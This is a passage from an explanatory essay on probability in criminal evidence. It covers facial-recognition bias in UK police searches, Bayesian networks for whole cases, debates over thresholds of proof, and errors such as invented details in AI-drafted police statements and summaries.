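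The people who worried about coincidences calculated how often searches of a given size will turn up an innocent person. A police force needs to know this when it sets a threshold, but the calculation doesn't show how likely it is that this particular person left the stain.

They were also right that cases built on a database hit are often weak, but the reason is that the prior odds of guilt are low. Those odds are much higher for someone detectives already had grounds to suspect than for someone who was simply in the database. If the hit is the only evidence, a court has to start by treating the person as one of thousands or millions of possible suspects.

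The argument for strengthening also depends on the search ruling out the people who don't match. The 2012 paper assumes that DNA typing is error-free. A face search that misses one culprit in ten rules out the rest of the gallery less firmly, and a ranked list without a threshold doesn't rule out anybody.

### Accuracy in recent tests

Facial recognition programs make very few mistakes on good images. In February 2023, a program from the French company IDEMIA found the right person 99.88 per cent of the time in NIST's test with a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had again come first with a gallery of that size and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since 2025.

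Fingerprint programs do about as well. In 2025 NIST restarted its large fingerprint search test after 13 years. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that a program from the company Tech5, searching 1.6 million index-finger images, missed one enrolled person in 1,000 and gave false hits in no more than one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't enrolled. Another firm has since reported a miss rate of one in 10,000 at the same false-hit rate, using all ten fingers, according to Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results*. But these results are for prints that somebody took on purpose, and a partial mark on a window sill is much harder to match.

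The National Physical Laboratory's test is the most useful for British police because it covers the program that forces use to search the Police National Database. That database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 face searches of it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images. It then repeated the searches with each volunteer's photograph removed from the gallery, so every hit was false.

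| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False-hit rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false-hit rate is the share of searches that return at least one face above the threshold when the person sought isn't in the database. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of a match. With the threshold set at 0.7, a third of these searches returned at least one face. Thresholds can't be carried over from one program to another, because each has its own scale.

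At a setting of 0.80, the program gave a false hit in about one search in ten for Black women and one in 1,000 for white women. With only 60 Black women among the volunteers, the true figure for them could easily be from 5 to 15 per cent, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A setting of 0.90 removed the false hits, but the program then found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white ones and 87 per cent of Black ones.

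A false hit harms someone in the gallery who resembles the person in the picture and is usually of the same ethnic group and sex. The laboratory estimated who would come first in mistaken searches if the mix of people searched for matched national arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the innocent people in first place. White men would be 69 per cent of those searched for but 29 per cent of the innocent people in first place. These shares are only a rough guide because the test gallery, unlike a real one, held equal numbers of each group.

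Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent.

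It is hard to tell how many useful leads the forces lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced true hits by only eight percentage points. If the same was true of real searches, most of the lists that disappeared contained only innocent people. But the laboratory used sharp, generally good-quality pictures, and in a blurred CCTV still the real culprit may also score too low to pass. Somebody would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads to find out.

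The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that, at the police setting, the program finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, rates that high appear only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, a firm that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. These figures do not show how many of the possible matches were correct.

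The real gallery is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. If false hits rise in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would produce about three false hits per search, and a threshold of 0.85 would produce about one in every five searches. This estimate is crude because the national database has a different mix of people and many photographs of the same people, but it shows that a false-hit rate is hard to interpret without the size of the gallery.

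The version police use dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen an IDEMIA program to replace it in a new national face-matching service, and had the National Physical Laboratory (2025) test the new program too. In December 2025, the Home Office said police could use the new program at settings with no significant demographic variation, and that operational testing would begin early in 2026. In November, the inspectorate still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

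The new program should be better, but the Home Office's assurance depends on the setting. The old program's false-hit rates also showed no statistically significant variation at 0.85, and police chose a lower setting. A difference too small to detect with 401 volunteers can produce many false hits in a gallery of 19 million. CaraComp cites research in which the program that performed best in March 2025 had a false-match rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Both rates may have been tiny, but a search of the national database makes millions of comparisons.

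## Can software combine all the evidence into a probability of guilt?

A face-search hit is one item of evidence, and a court has to weigh it with the rest of the evidence in the case. Bayes' rule allows this in principle, because the odds after one item become the prior odds for the next. But simply multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the wrong result when two items share a cause, because the second then adds less than it would on its own.

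A Bayesian network is a diagram that keeps track of such connections. Each proposition and each item of evidence has its own box, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects how probable the second is. Each box has a table of probabilities, which somebody has to fill in. When the user enters what investigators found, the software recalculates the probability of everything still unknown. According to *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018), nobody had an efficient way to do this until the late 1980s, except for trivial diagrams.

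### Two identifications of one man

Suppose the neighbour in Cole's case also glimpsed the man in the alley, and picked Cole out of a line-up after the face search produced his name. Before the search, 1,000 other men were each as likely as Cole to be the burglar, so the prior odds that it was Cole were 1 to 1,000. The picture is blurred, so a hit is only 100 times as probable if Cole is the man as if he isn't. The neighbour's identification is 20 times as probable if he is the man as if he isn't.

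Multiplying everything gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent. But the search found Cole because he looks like the man in the picture. If he is innocent, he is an unusually good lookalike, and the neighbour could easily make the same mistake as the program.

A network for this needs four boxes. The figures are invented, but they produce the two ratios above.

| Box | Probabilities |
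|---|---|
| Cole is the burglar | 1 in 1,001 |
| Cole looks very like the burglar | Certain if he is the burglar, 1% if he isn't |
| The search returns Cole | 90% if he looks very like the burglar, otherwise 0 |
| The neighbour picks Cole | 60% if he is the burglar, 30% if he is an innocent lookalike, 2.7% if he is any other innocent man |

Taken alone, the line-up has a ratio of 20, because the neighbour would pick an innocent man about 3 per cent of the time. After the search, the only innocent men still in question are lookalikes, whom she would pick 30 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 60 divided by 30, or 2. The odds are then 100 × 2 / 1,000, or 1 to 5, and the probability that Cole is the burglar is 17 per cent.

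Counting men gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 innocent men, ten look very like the burglar. The search would return nine of them, and the neighbour would pick 2.7 of the nine on average. The real burglar has a 54 per cent chance of being identified at both stages. So the chance that a man identified at both stages is the burglar is 0.54 out of 3.24, or one in six.

A detective could honestly describe this evidence as two identifications. If the person drawing the network leaves out the box for resemblance, the software will return 67 per cent without flagging the omission. It calculates correctly from whatever network it is given, so most of the skill is in drawing the network.

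Real cases need more boxes. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, describe a network for an invented burglary in which about four men cut through a metal grille and one of them punched a guard, whose nose bled. Police caught a suspect nearby with a spray of blood on his jumper, and the jumper's fibres matched a tuft left on the grille. The diagram has separate boxes for the number of offenders, who left the fibres and who threw the punch, because the suspect could be one of the burglars without having done either. It also has a box for the shape of the stain, which helps to show whether the blood could be the suspect's own.

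### A program for thinking of other explanations

A network can weigh only the explanations that somebody has put into it. In the 2000s, a group of British computer scientists, lawyers and statisticians designed a program to suggest other explanations. They were responding to a series of miscarriages of justice, including the wrongful convictions of the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four for bombings. Keppens and Schafer, in *Knowledge Based Crime Scenario Modelling*, cite research which found that police often settled on a suspect very early and then looked for evidence against that person.

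The program starts from what investigators have found, such as a man's body hanging from a rope. It works backwards through a store of cause-and-effect rules to every explanation it can build, in this case suicide, murder and accident. Then it works forwards from each explanation to other evidence that should exist if it is true, such as wounds from a struggle or a particular kind of knot. Finally, it turns the explanations and evidence into a Bayesian network and ranks the tests that police could do next.

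The ranking uses entropy, which measures how widely doubt is spread over the possible answers. The program multiplies each probability by its logarithm to base 2, adds the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain, and about 1.58 when three are equally likely. *A scenario-driven decision support system for serious crime investigation* (Shen, Keppens and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which the probabilities start at 22 per cent for murder, 33 per cent for suicide and 45 per cent for accident, so the entropy is 1.53.

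A blood test for anaesthetics has a 17 per cent chance of finding some. If it does, accident drops to 11 per cent, and the entropy to 1.38. If it doesn't, the entropy is 1.51. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is 1.49, so the test would probably not settle much. Suppose it does find an anaesthetic. The program then ranks the next steps by how much of the remaining doubt each should remove:

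| Next step | Share of remaining doubt it should remove |
|---|---|
| Analyse the knot | 29% |
| Examine the body | 19% |
| Look for a cutting tool nearby | 14% |
| Look for signs of earlier hangings | 1.5% |
| Check the eyes for tiny haemorrhages | 0% |

Checking the eyes for haemorrhages comes last because all three explanations involve asphyxiation, which causes such haemorrhages. A detective who already believed it was murder might count them as support for that belief.

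Keppens, Shen and Schafer use the same example in an earlier paper, *Probabilistic Abductive Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies in Crime Investigation*, and acknowledge that they chose the probabilities arbitrarily, to illustrate the method. The store of rules is also a weak point. In the version that Keppens and Schafer describe, the only possible cause of defensive wounds was an attack by another person, so the program, though meant to prevent tunnel vision, could not have suggested that the dead man had been in an unrelated fight.

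Police do not appear to have used the system described in *Compositional Bayesian Modelling for Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies* (Keppens, Shen and Price, 2011). The paper reports that detectives, forensic scientists and lawyers who saw a prototype found it helpful, especially for beginners, and that several suggested using it for training. But the team had evaluated it only on a fairly small example, and expected that building a reasonably complete store of rules would be the greatest obstacle to putting it into service.

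The designers also made clear that the program should help police find evidence, and that courts should not use its probabilities to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. This limit is sensible because the two uses carry different risks. If the program ranks a test too highly, police waste a day in the laboratory, and the test result may still correct the mistake, but there is no similar check on a wrong probability of guilt at trial.

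### The death at Simonshaven

Other researchers have tried to model an entire real case. In 2011 a woman died violently while visiting a recreation area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven with her husband. He said a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and he woke to find her dead. A court convicted him of manslaughter. It then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area, and that police had found a map at his home with crosses near the murder scenes. The husband appealed, and the appeal court convicted him again.

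Fenton and colleagues built a network for the case in about 24 hours of combined work. Before they entered any evidence, it gave a probability of about 1 per cent that the husband was the killer. They then added the evidence in stages.

| Evidence added | Probability that he killed her |
|---|---|
| Motive and physical ability | 21% |
| Associates said he owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at a pumping station where he could have dumped it | 53% |
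| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness contradicted his account of the walk | 96% |
| Police found no man in the bushes, but handled the scene badly | 80% |
| Evidence about the other killer | 46% |
| The other killer did not fit the husband's description | 74% |

The team took 95 per cent as the standard for conviction, so on this model the courts should have acquitted him. To test how much the result depended on their guesses, they changed the network's 99 probabilities one at a time. Only seven could raise the result above 95 per cent, so the team concluded that the model was reasonably robust.

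That conclusion is too generous. They changed the numbers one at a time, although several could be wrong at once. They also report that the probability of guilt rises to just over 95 per cent if only ten people were in the wood, and that a better way of estimating how many were there would probably have given a lower figure than theirs. So the verdict might depend on how many people were in the wood that day.

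Meester (2020), a Dutch mathematician who works on forensic cases, adds in a reply, *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, that two teams working separately would produce very different networks. Changing the numbers inside one network doesn't show what another network would give. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman also found too little evidence to convict when he analysed the case with Bayes' rule. But Prakken, Bex and Mackor, in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, note that his answer might well have been above his threshold if he had used the other team's newer method for setting the prior.

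The model was more useful for showing which evidence mattered most. Its probability of guilt fell to about 18 per cent if the forensic evidence about the gun was unreliable. A defence lawyer who learned this would know to focus on that evidence.

### Priors and the presumption of innocence

All these calculations need prior odds, and critics say that giving a defendant any prior probability of guilt breaches the presumption of innocence. But the presumption can't require a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could convict anybody. Mortera and Dawid suggest that the presumption means initially treating the defendant the same as any other possible culprit. Fenton and colleagues did this by treating the husband as no more likely to be the killer than anyone else in the wood. *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court* (2024) also concludes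 that the supposed conflict is not a real problem.

This deals with the principle but not with how many other people to count. With 1,000 other possible burglars, the evidence against Cole gave a probability of 17 per cent. With 200, perhaps because the court thinks the burglar must have been local, the same evidence gives 50 per cent. If the court uses Cole's address to reduce the number in this way, it must not count the address against him again.

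A forensic scientist can leave the prior probability of guilt to each juror, but a program that calculates a probability of guilt needs a prior before it can run, and the person who chooses it is unlikely to be a juror.

### From Collins to Adams

The modern argument about probability in court began with a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor invented a probability for each feature, multiplied them together, and told the jury that the chance of another such couple was 1 in 12 million. He treated the beard and the moustache as independent, although most men with beards also have moustaches. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968).

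Two scholars then proposed teaching jurors to use Bayes' rule properly. The American law professor Laurence Tribe replied in 1971 with "Trial by Mathematics", still the best-known attack on the idea. He argued that evidence with a number attached would lead jurors to neglect evidence without one, such as a witness's manner or a doubtful motive, and that the mathematics would make guesses look objective. He also thought that a court should not convict someone after announcing an exact amount of doubt about their guilt.

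A network partly resolves the first complaint because it can include soft evidence. Fenton and colleagues gave the passing witnesses a 90 per cent chance of being credible and the husband's associates 30 per cent. But they left out some evidence, including testimony that the couple had been getting on better in the weeks before the death, to keep the diagram readable and to finish on time.

In England, the defence brought Bayes' rule to court, at the 1995 rape trial of Denis Adams. The prosecution relied on a DNA match that it put at 1 in 200 million. The other evidence favoured Adams. The victim did not pick him out and said he did not look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence expert, the statistician Peter Donnelly, used illustrative figures to show the jury how to combine the evidence. If the prior odds of guilt were 1 to 200,000, and innocence made the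 victim's evidence nine times more probable and the alibi evidence twice as probable, then the odds before the DNA were 3.6 million to 1 against guilt. A match of 1 in 200 million changes those odds to 55 to 1 in favour of guilt. But the defence disputed that match figure, and with a match of 1 in 2 million the probability of guilt would be only 36 per cent.

The jury convicted. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they did not want to use the formula. The court added that the method drew jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity", and that they should rely on common sense and their knowledge of the world. Jurors at the retrial received a questionnaire for entering their own figures, and they also convicted. In 1997 the court dismissed a second appeal and again discouraged the method.

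The court was right that jurors can't easily learn probability in a jury room. But they also can't tell by common sense that the case against Adams changes completely if the chance of a random DNA match is 1 in 2 million rather than 1 in 200 million, since both figures make the evidence sound overwhelming. Software could do the calculation for them, but that wouldn't answer the court's deeper objection that jurors should not use a formula in place of their own judgment.

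Mr Justice Mostyn, an English judge, disagrees. He used probability in two family cases, and the Court of Appeal criticised him for it in 2018. He and a mathematician responded in an article defending him, where they argue that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradicting themselves (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019). They don't claim that a Bayesian approach is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding.

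### How exact are the numbers?

Dutch courts have rejected these calculations more often. Meester reports that parties submitted Bayesian analyses of a full case at least five times over a few years, and that the court dismissed every one. One court doubted whether anyone could put reliable numbers on the parts, and said that using numbers "creates an impression of objectivity".

Meester agrees with the courts, although he uses Bayesian reasoning in his own casework. Dahlman had judged one bundle of evidence to be five times more likely if the husband was guilty than if he was innocent, and Meester asks why the number should be 5 rather than 2 or 25. Because these ratios are multiplied together, if ten of them are each twice as large as they should be, the final odds are about 1,000 times too large.

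Fenton and colleagues reply that jurors have to make such guesses anyway, and that putting numbers on them lets the other side see and challenge them. This is a fair defence of using the method for argument or training, but a weak defence of the final figure, because nobody can check it. Developers of DNA software have a large collection of test cases with known answers. Testing murder models in the same way would require many real cases, each with its own network, in which the truth is known independently of the verdict. Nobody has such a collection, so nobody can show that defendants whom these models rate at 90 per cent are guilty nine times out of ten.

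Meester uses numbers only when they are well founded and relevant, and otherwise helps judges with the logic. He also worries that unfounded calculations will discredit sound ones, such as those for DNA, and says this has begun to happen in the Netherlands.

### A hundred prisoners

Even a reliable probability of guilt might not justify a conviction. In a standard example from legal philosophy, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard while one refuses. The only recording is too blurred to show which one refused. If prosecutors charge one prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him.

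One explanation is that the evidence would be the same if he were the prisoner who refused. A DNA match, by contrast, would very probably not have happened if the suspect were innocent. Both kinds of evidence may lead to a probability of 99 per cent, but only the DNA match depends on what this particular man did.

Some Bayesians accept the 99 per cent and think the reluctance is a mistake. Convicting all 100 prisoners would produce one wrongful conviction, a lower error rate than many kinds of evidence can achieve. But a prisoner who knew the law worked this way would have no reason to refuse to join in. The example shows at least that a high probability may not be sufficient for guilt, and that a court needs to know what kind of evidence produced it. Group statistics can also enter a network less visibly, for example through a prior based on how many men in Cole's street have burglary convictions.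 That prior would count against him however he had behaved.

### Evidence that nobody collected

A probability of 74 per cent could come from three items of evidence or from three hundred. Prakken and colleagues describe the objection that probability theory has trouble representing this difference, which philosophers call the weight of evidence. Meester gives the example of a crashed car that had two people in it, with nothing to show who was driving. Ordinary probability would normally give each a 50 per cent chance of having been the driver, the same figure a court might reach after hearing strong evidence on both sides.

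A network can take some gaps into account. In the Simonshaven model, the failure to find a man in the bushes counted less heavily against the husband because police had not sealed off the area quickly. But this works only for gaps the builders noticed. If nobody in Cole's case checks whether the blood on the window frame is under the fresh paint, a network without a box for the paint will give the same probability as if the question did not exist.

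The entropy method is a better response because it can identify a missing test that would probably change the answer. A court could then ask why police had not done that test. Whether its absence should lead to an acquittal is a legal question about who must produce evidence.

### Ten guilty men

Even if a court had a probability of guilt it could trust, it would still need to decide how high that probability must be to convict. Decision theory's rule is to choose the option with the lower expected harm. Suppose the probability of guilt is *p*, and convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If acquitting a guilty person counts as 1 unit of harm, convicting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *p*. Convicting has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 10/11, or about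 91 per cent.

The figure of ten comes from the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone, who wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred, which raises the threshold to 99 per cent. The 95 per cent that Fenton and colleagues used implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If ten people were in the wood at Simonshaven, the husband would be guilty under Blackstone's ratio but not under Franklin's, on the same evidence.

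No calculation can choose between them. In *The decisionalization of individualization*, Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni (2016) apply the same theory to fingerprint identification and point out that the theory shows how to combine the values of the possible outcomes but not what those values should be. Most people can at least rank the outcomes, with the two correct results at the top and the wrongful accusation at the bottom. How far down they place the guilty person who goes free depends on what they think punishment is for and how much they fear crime.

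The answer could also vary with the charge. Releasing a serial killer does more harm than releasing a shoplifter, so the rule could set a lower threshold for murder than for shoplifting, unless the harm of a wrongful conviction rises at least in proportion. Many people would find it unacceptable to require less proof for the most serious crimes.

Writing any threshold into law would also mean openly accepting some chance that a convicted person is innocent, which at 91 per cent is one in 11. Tribe thought that admitting this would damage trials. English judges give no number and tell jurors only that they must be sure, though leaving the number out doesn't make wrongful convictions any rarer. If a company sold courts a program with the threshold set at 91 per cent, its engineers would have decided how much risk of a wrongful conviction every defendant should bear.

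## What happens when software reads the whole case file?

Building a Bayesian network for one case takes hours of skilled work. Programs built on large language models don't need that preparation. An officer gives them interview recordings, statements and the contents of a phone, and they return a timeline, a summary or a list of suggested enquiries. Their prose can change a reader's view of a case, but it doesn't usually include a probability of guilt that an expert could dispute.

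### Tools in use and on trial

Avon and Somerset Police tried an Australian program called Söze in a six-week pilot that its chief constable approved in 2024. *AI in disclosure*, a page by the London law firm Lewis Nedas, explains that Söze searches calls, messages and documents, finds links between suspects and tracks their movements. The force's best-known claim is that Söze did 81 years of manual work in just over a day, but when the firm wrote the page, the force hadn't said whether it would buy the program. British police are also working with the American company Palantir to develop AI tools that analyse mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

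Sims, in *Launch of PoliceAI realised to "speed up investigations and fight crime"*, reports that the government wants every force to have the evidence-sorting tools from PoliceAI's pilots in 2027, and that PoliceAI promises independent tests of accuracy and bias. Disclosure is the most delicate job for such tools because prosecutors must give the defence any material that might undermine their case or help the defendant, and a program that sorts the material affects what the defence sees.

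In the United States, TRULEO, which summarises case files, can also turn an officer's voicemail into a draft report. Its better-known rival is Draft One, made by Axon, the company behind the Taser. It transcribes body-camera audio and writes a report with gaps, which the officer fills in before correcting and signing the report. SmarterArticles' *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026) gives Axon's own figures of about 600 police departments and 600,000 reports. According to The Justice Gap, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, have halted the use of AI-drafted police narratives because the software might invent details.

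China has built software of this kind for prosecutors and judges as well as police. Shanghai's courts and the speech-recognition company iFlytek began work on the "206 system" on 6 February 2017, the date that gave it its name. It compares a case file with a checklist of the evidence that each type of offence requires, then flags gaps, procedural defects and contradictions between documents. If the people who wrote the checklist thought to include it, the system could draw attention to a test that nobody has done, such as whether the blood in Cole's case is under the fresh paint. The software can confirm that a file contains a signed confession, but not that the confession is true. Most descriptions of the system come from the courts and companies behind it, or from Chinese state media, so outsiders can't easily judge its accuracy.

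### From a recording to a summary

Suppose Cole tells the detective that he cut his hand on the window frame "a fortnight before". A program first has to turn the recording into text. If the sound is poor, it may write "the night before", an error that is hard to spot because the sentence is still grammatical.

Some tools then use a language model to tidy the transcript and work out who was speaking. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, cite research showing that this can add errors if the developers haven't trained the model for the job. They also warn that a model's built-in filters may remove swearing, although whether someone committed an offence can depend on the exact words. A transcript leaves out anything nobody mentioned, such as a bruise the officer could see.

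Next, the program extracts names, places and times and arranges them in a timeline. Cole's injury now appears on the night before the break-in, two weeks after the repair he says caused it.

The detective also wants to know whether anything on Cole's phone supports his account. A phone may hold more text than a language model can process at once, so many tools add a retrieval step. They cut the text into passages and convert each one into a list of numbers, as a face search does with photographs. The program then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and passes only those to the language model. If the homeowner once texted Cole, "Thanks again, hope the hand's healing," a search for messages about the burglary may rank that text too low to reach the model, because it mentions neither a window nor a crime.

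Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent things, because it can draw on real documents, but doesn't prevent it. A missed passage matters less when the alternative is no search at all. Calder and colleagues give the example of looking for a person on a bicycle in video that would take weeks to watch. Any frames the program finds are a gain. But the search can't show that no cyclist was there, and a summary can easily present a failure to find something as proof that it doesn't exist.

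Finally, the model writes the summary. It produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, so it may fill a gap with whatever such documents usually contain. Even if it invents nothing, one misheard word and one missed text could make Cole's innocent explanation look like a lie. The summary could report that he admits hurting his hand the night before the burglary, that this contradicts his story about the repair, and that no messages support him.

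### How an error passes down the chain

Northumbria University led the most thorough study of these tools in Britain. For *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (2026), Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues interviewed police officers, lawyers, officials and suppliers. *AI in policing* (2026), the university's summary of the findings, lists 27 of the 70 tools the project mapped as in live use and about 34 as on trial. It warns that when one AI system feeds another, errors may carry over and compound at each stage.

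Errors add up quickly as details pass from one program to the next. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of four programs passes on 98 per cent of the important details correctly, and that their errors are independent. The chance that a detail survives all four is 0.98 to the power 4, or about 92 per cent. In a file with 50 important details, about four would be wrong or missing at the end, on average. Real error rates for each step are hard to find, and Calder and colleagues think the combined risk may be difficult to quantify.

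The errors also become harder to see. An officer who compares the summary with the timeline will find only the mistakes made in writing the summary. She has to go back to the recording to catch "the night before". A program could help by linking each sentence to the moment in the interview that supports it. Calder and colleagues suggest that police should ask why they can't use the information in its raw form.

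A chain of programs can also create false support. One use that Calder and colleagues list is searching several witness statements for passages that corroborate one another. If the same model drafted all the statements, it may have given them similar wording or the same plausible detail, and the search tool would then report agreement that the witnesses never expressed. A defence lawyer could also use the similarity to suggest that two honest officers had colluded.

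Errors may eventually spread beyond the police. In England and Wales, the police prepare a case summary before the charging decision, and this becomes the basis of the prosecution's case if the defendant pleads guilty. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of magistrates' court cases and 61 per cent of Crown Court cases end in guilty pleas. No witness gives evidence at a trial in those cases, so an invented detail could pass from a statement into the summary and then influence the sentence. Like most of Calder and colleagues' 42 examples, this one comes from reasoning rather than from real cases.

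The Northumbria study also found that the promised "human in the loop", a person who checks the output, often exists in name only. It adds that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly perfect. Suppose a program gets one detail in 50 wrong and officers catch nine in ten of those errors, leaving one detail in 500 wrong in the final document. If a better program gets only one in 400 wrong but officers no longer check, the final document is slightly worse. The unchecked document is more accurate only if the program's error rate falls below one in 500.

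### Invented details in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a program called ADA on video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribed each interview and, two or three minutes after receiving the audio, produced a draft witness statement, a risk assessment form and a summary for colleagues. The officer corrected the statement and the victim signed it.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the first version. They found these inventions in the developers' error log:

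- a description of a woman's height and hair, though the victim had given none
- a statement that a man had a known history of violence
- a time of day for a threat, though the victim had mentioned no time
- a statement that the weather was clear and nothing blocked the victim's view of two people outside a house

English courts judge an identification partly by the light, the distance and whether anything was in the way. The program had added the sort of sentence a good statement should contain, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. An obvious mistake, such as the name of an Indian politician that appeared in one transcript, does less harm because an officer will delete it.

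Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also printed disguised extracts from an officer's statement and ADA's statement about the same events. The officer wrote that the man put his hands round the victim's neck but didn't squeeze. In ADA's statement, he attempted to strangle her. Strangulation has been a separate offence in England and Wales since 2022, so the choice of verb could affect the charge. The officer also wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, whereas in ADA's statement he took it and ended the call.

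They then compared the readability of 14 AI statements and eight written by officers, using a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Higher scores mean easier text, and 60 to 70 counts as plain English. The AI statements averaged 53.1 and the officers' 63.1. ADA made fewer than half as many grammatical errors as the officers, but that is a doubtful advantage in a document that should be in the witness's own words. One officer noticed that ADA had used the word "insidious", which the victim had never said.

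The samples of test transcripts and closed cases were small, and none came from a live prosecution. Invented details became rarer as the developers worked on the program, and a second version was ready for testing when the evaluation ended. But omissions were common. The force's limited data suggested that ADA added about 18 minutes of work per incident, partly because officers had to check its drafts. Officers who found writing difficult, including one with dyslexia, benefited most.

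Officers were reassured that the victim also reads the statement before signing it, but that check is weaker than it sounds. Milne, in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, points out that inaccurate information received after an event can change what a witness remembers. A victim who reads that the threat came at around six o'clock may accept that time even if it is wrong, and later sincerely repeat it in court.

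### A match that never took place

In 2025 the authorities barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, partly on the basis of West Midlands Police intelligence that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, not from a Google search as the force had previously believed. He retired early that month, and Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) lists the Copilot error among the reasons.

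This was a clear example of over-reliance, though not a criminal case. Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up West Ham's fixtures. The episode also shows how people can lose track of where a claim came from. Once somebody had copied the invented match into a police document, it looked like any other intelligence, and even the force was wrong about which program had produced it.

The Derbyshire detective, by contrast, is suspected of perverting the course of justice. Police Professional reported that when the investigation became public in June 2026, the force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests, and prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected.

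If the allegation is true, it is a case of misuse, not over-reliance, because an officer who knowingly fabricates a statement isn't trusting the program that wrote it. Training officers to check AI output wouldn't prevent this, but a secure record of every prompt and draft might deter it and would help clear a wrongly accused officer. Hertfordshire had to disclose all versions of its transcripts and statements, but Calder and colleagues found no general agreement on whether forces must record and keep such drafts.

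### Language models as jurors

Researchers have also asked language models for verdicts. In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (2025), Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short case that an earlier study had given to people. A masked man fires a shot into the floor during a failed shop robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a pistol, and a firearms examiner compares a bullet test-fired from it with the one from the shop. There is no other significant evidence.

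The team used seven versions of the examiner's conclusion, with and without a cross-examination. In half the runs, the model also received a report by US presidential advisers that criticised firearms comparison. They ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times, which made 5,600 responses. The model returned a guilty verdict in 525 of them, or 9.4 per cent, against 50.4 per cent for the people in the earlier study. Five of the seven conclusions show the pattern:

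| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty verdicts | Average probability that the defendant fired the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 40% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.3% | 51% |
| A match, meaning "more likely than not" the same gun | 9.6% | 61% |
| A match, with no qualification | 12.2% | 62% |
| A match, in the US Department of Justice's wording | 19.0% | 63% |

People had given similar probabilities but far more guilty verdicts. The model therefore seems to have read the evidence much as they did but required more certainty to convict. Its verdicts fit its probabilities better, since 60 per cent is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, it convicted in 77 of 800 runs in which the examiner went no further than "more likely than not".

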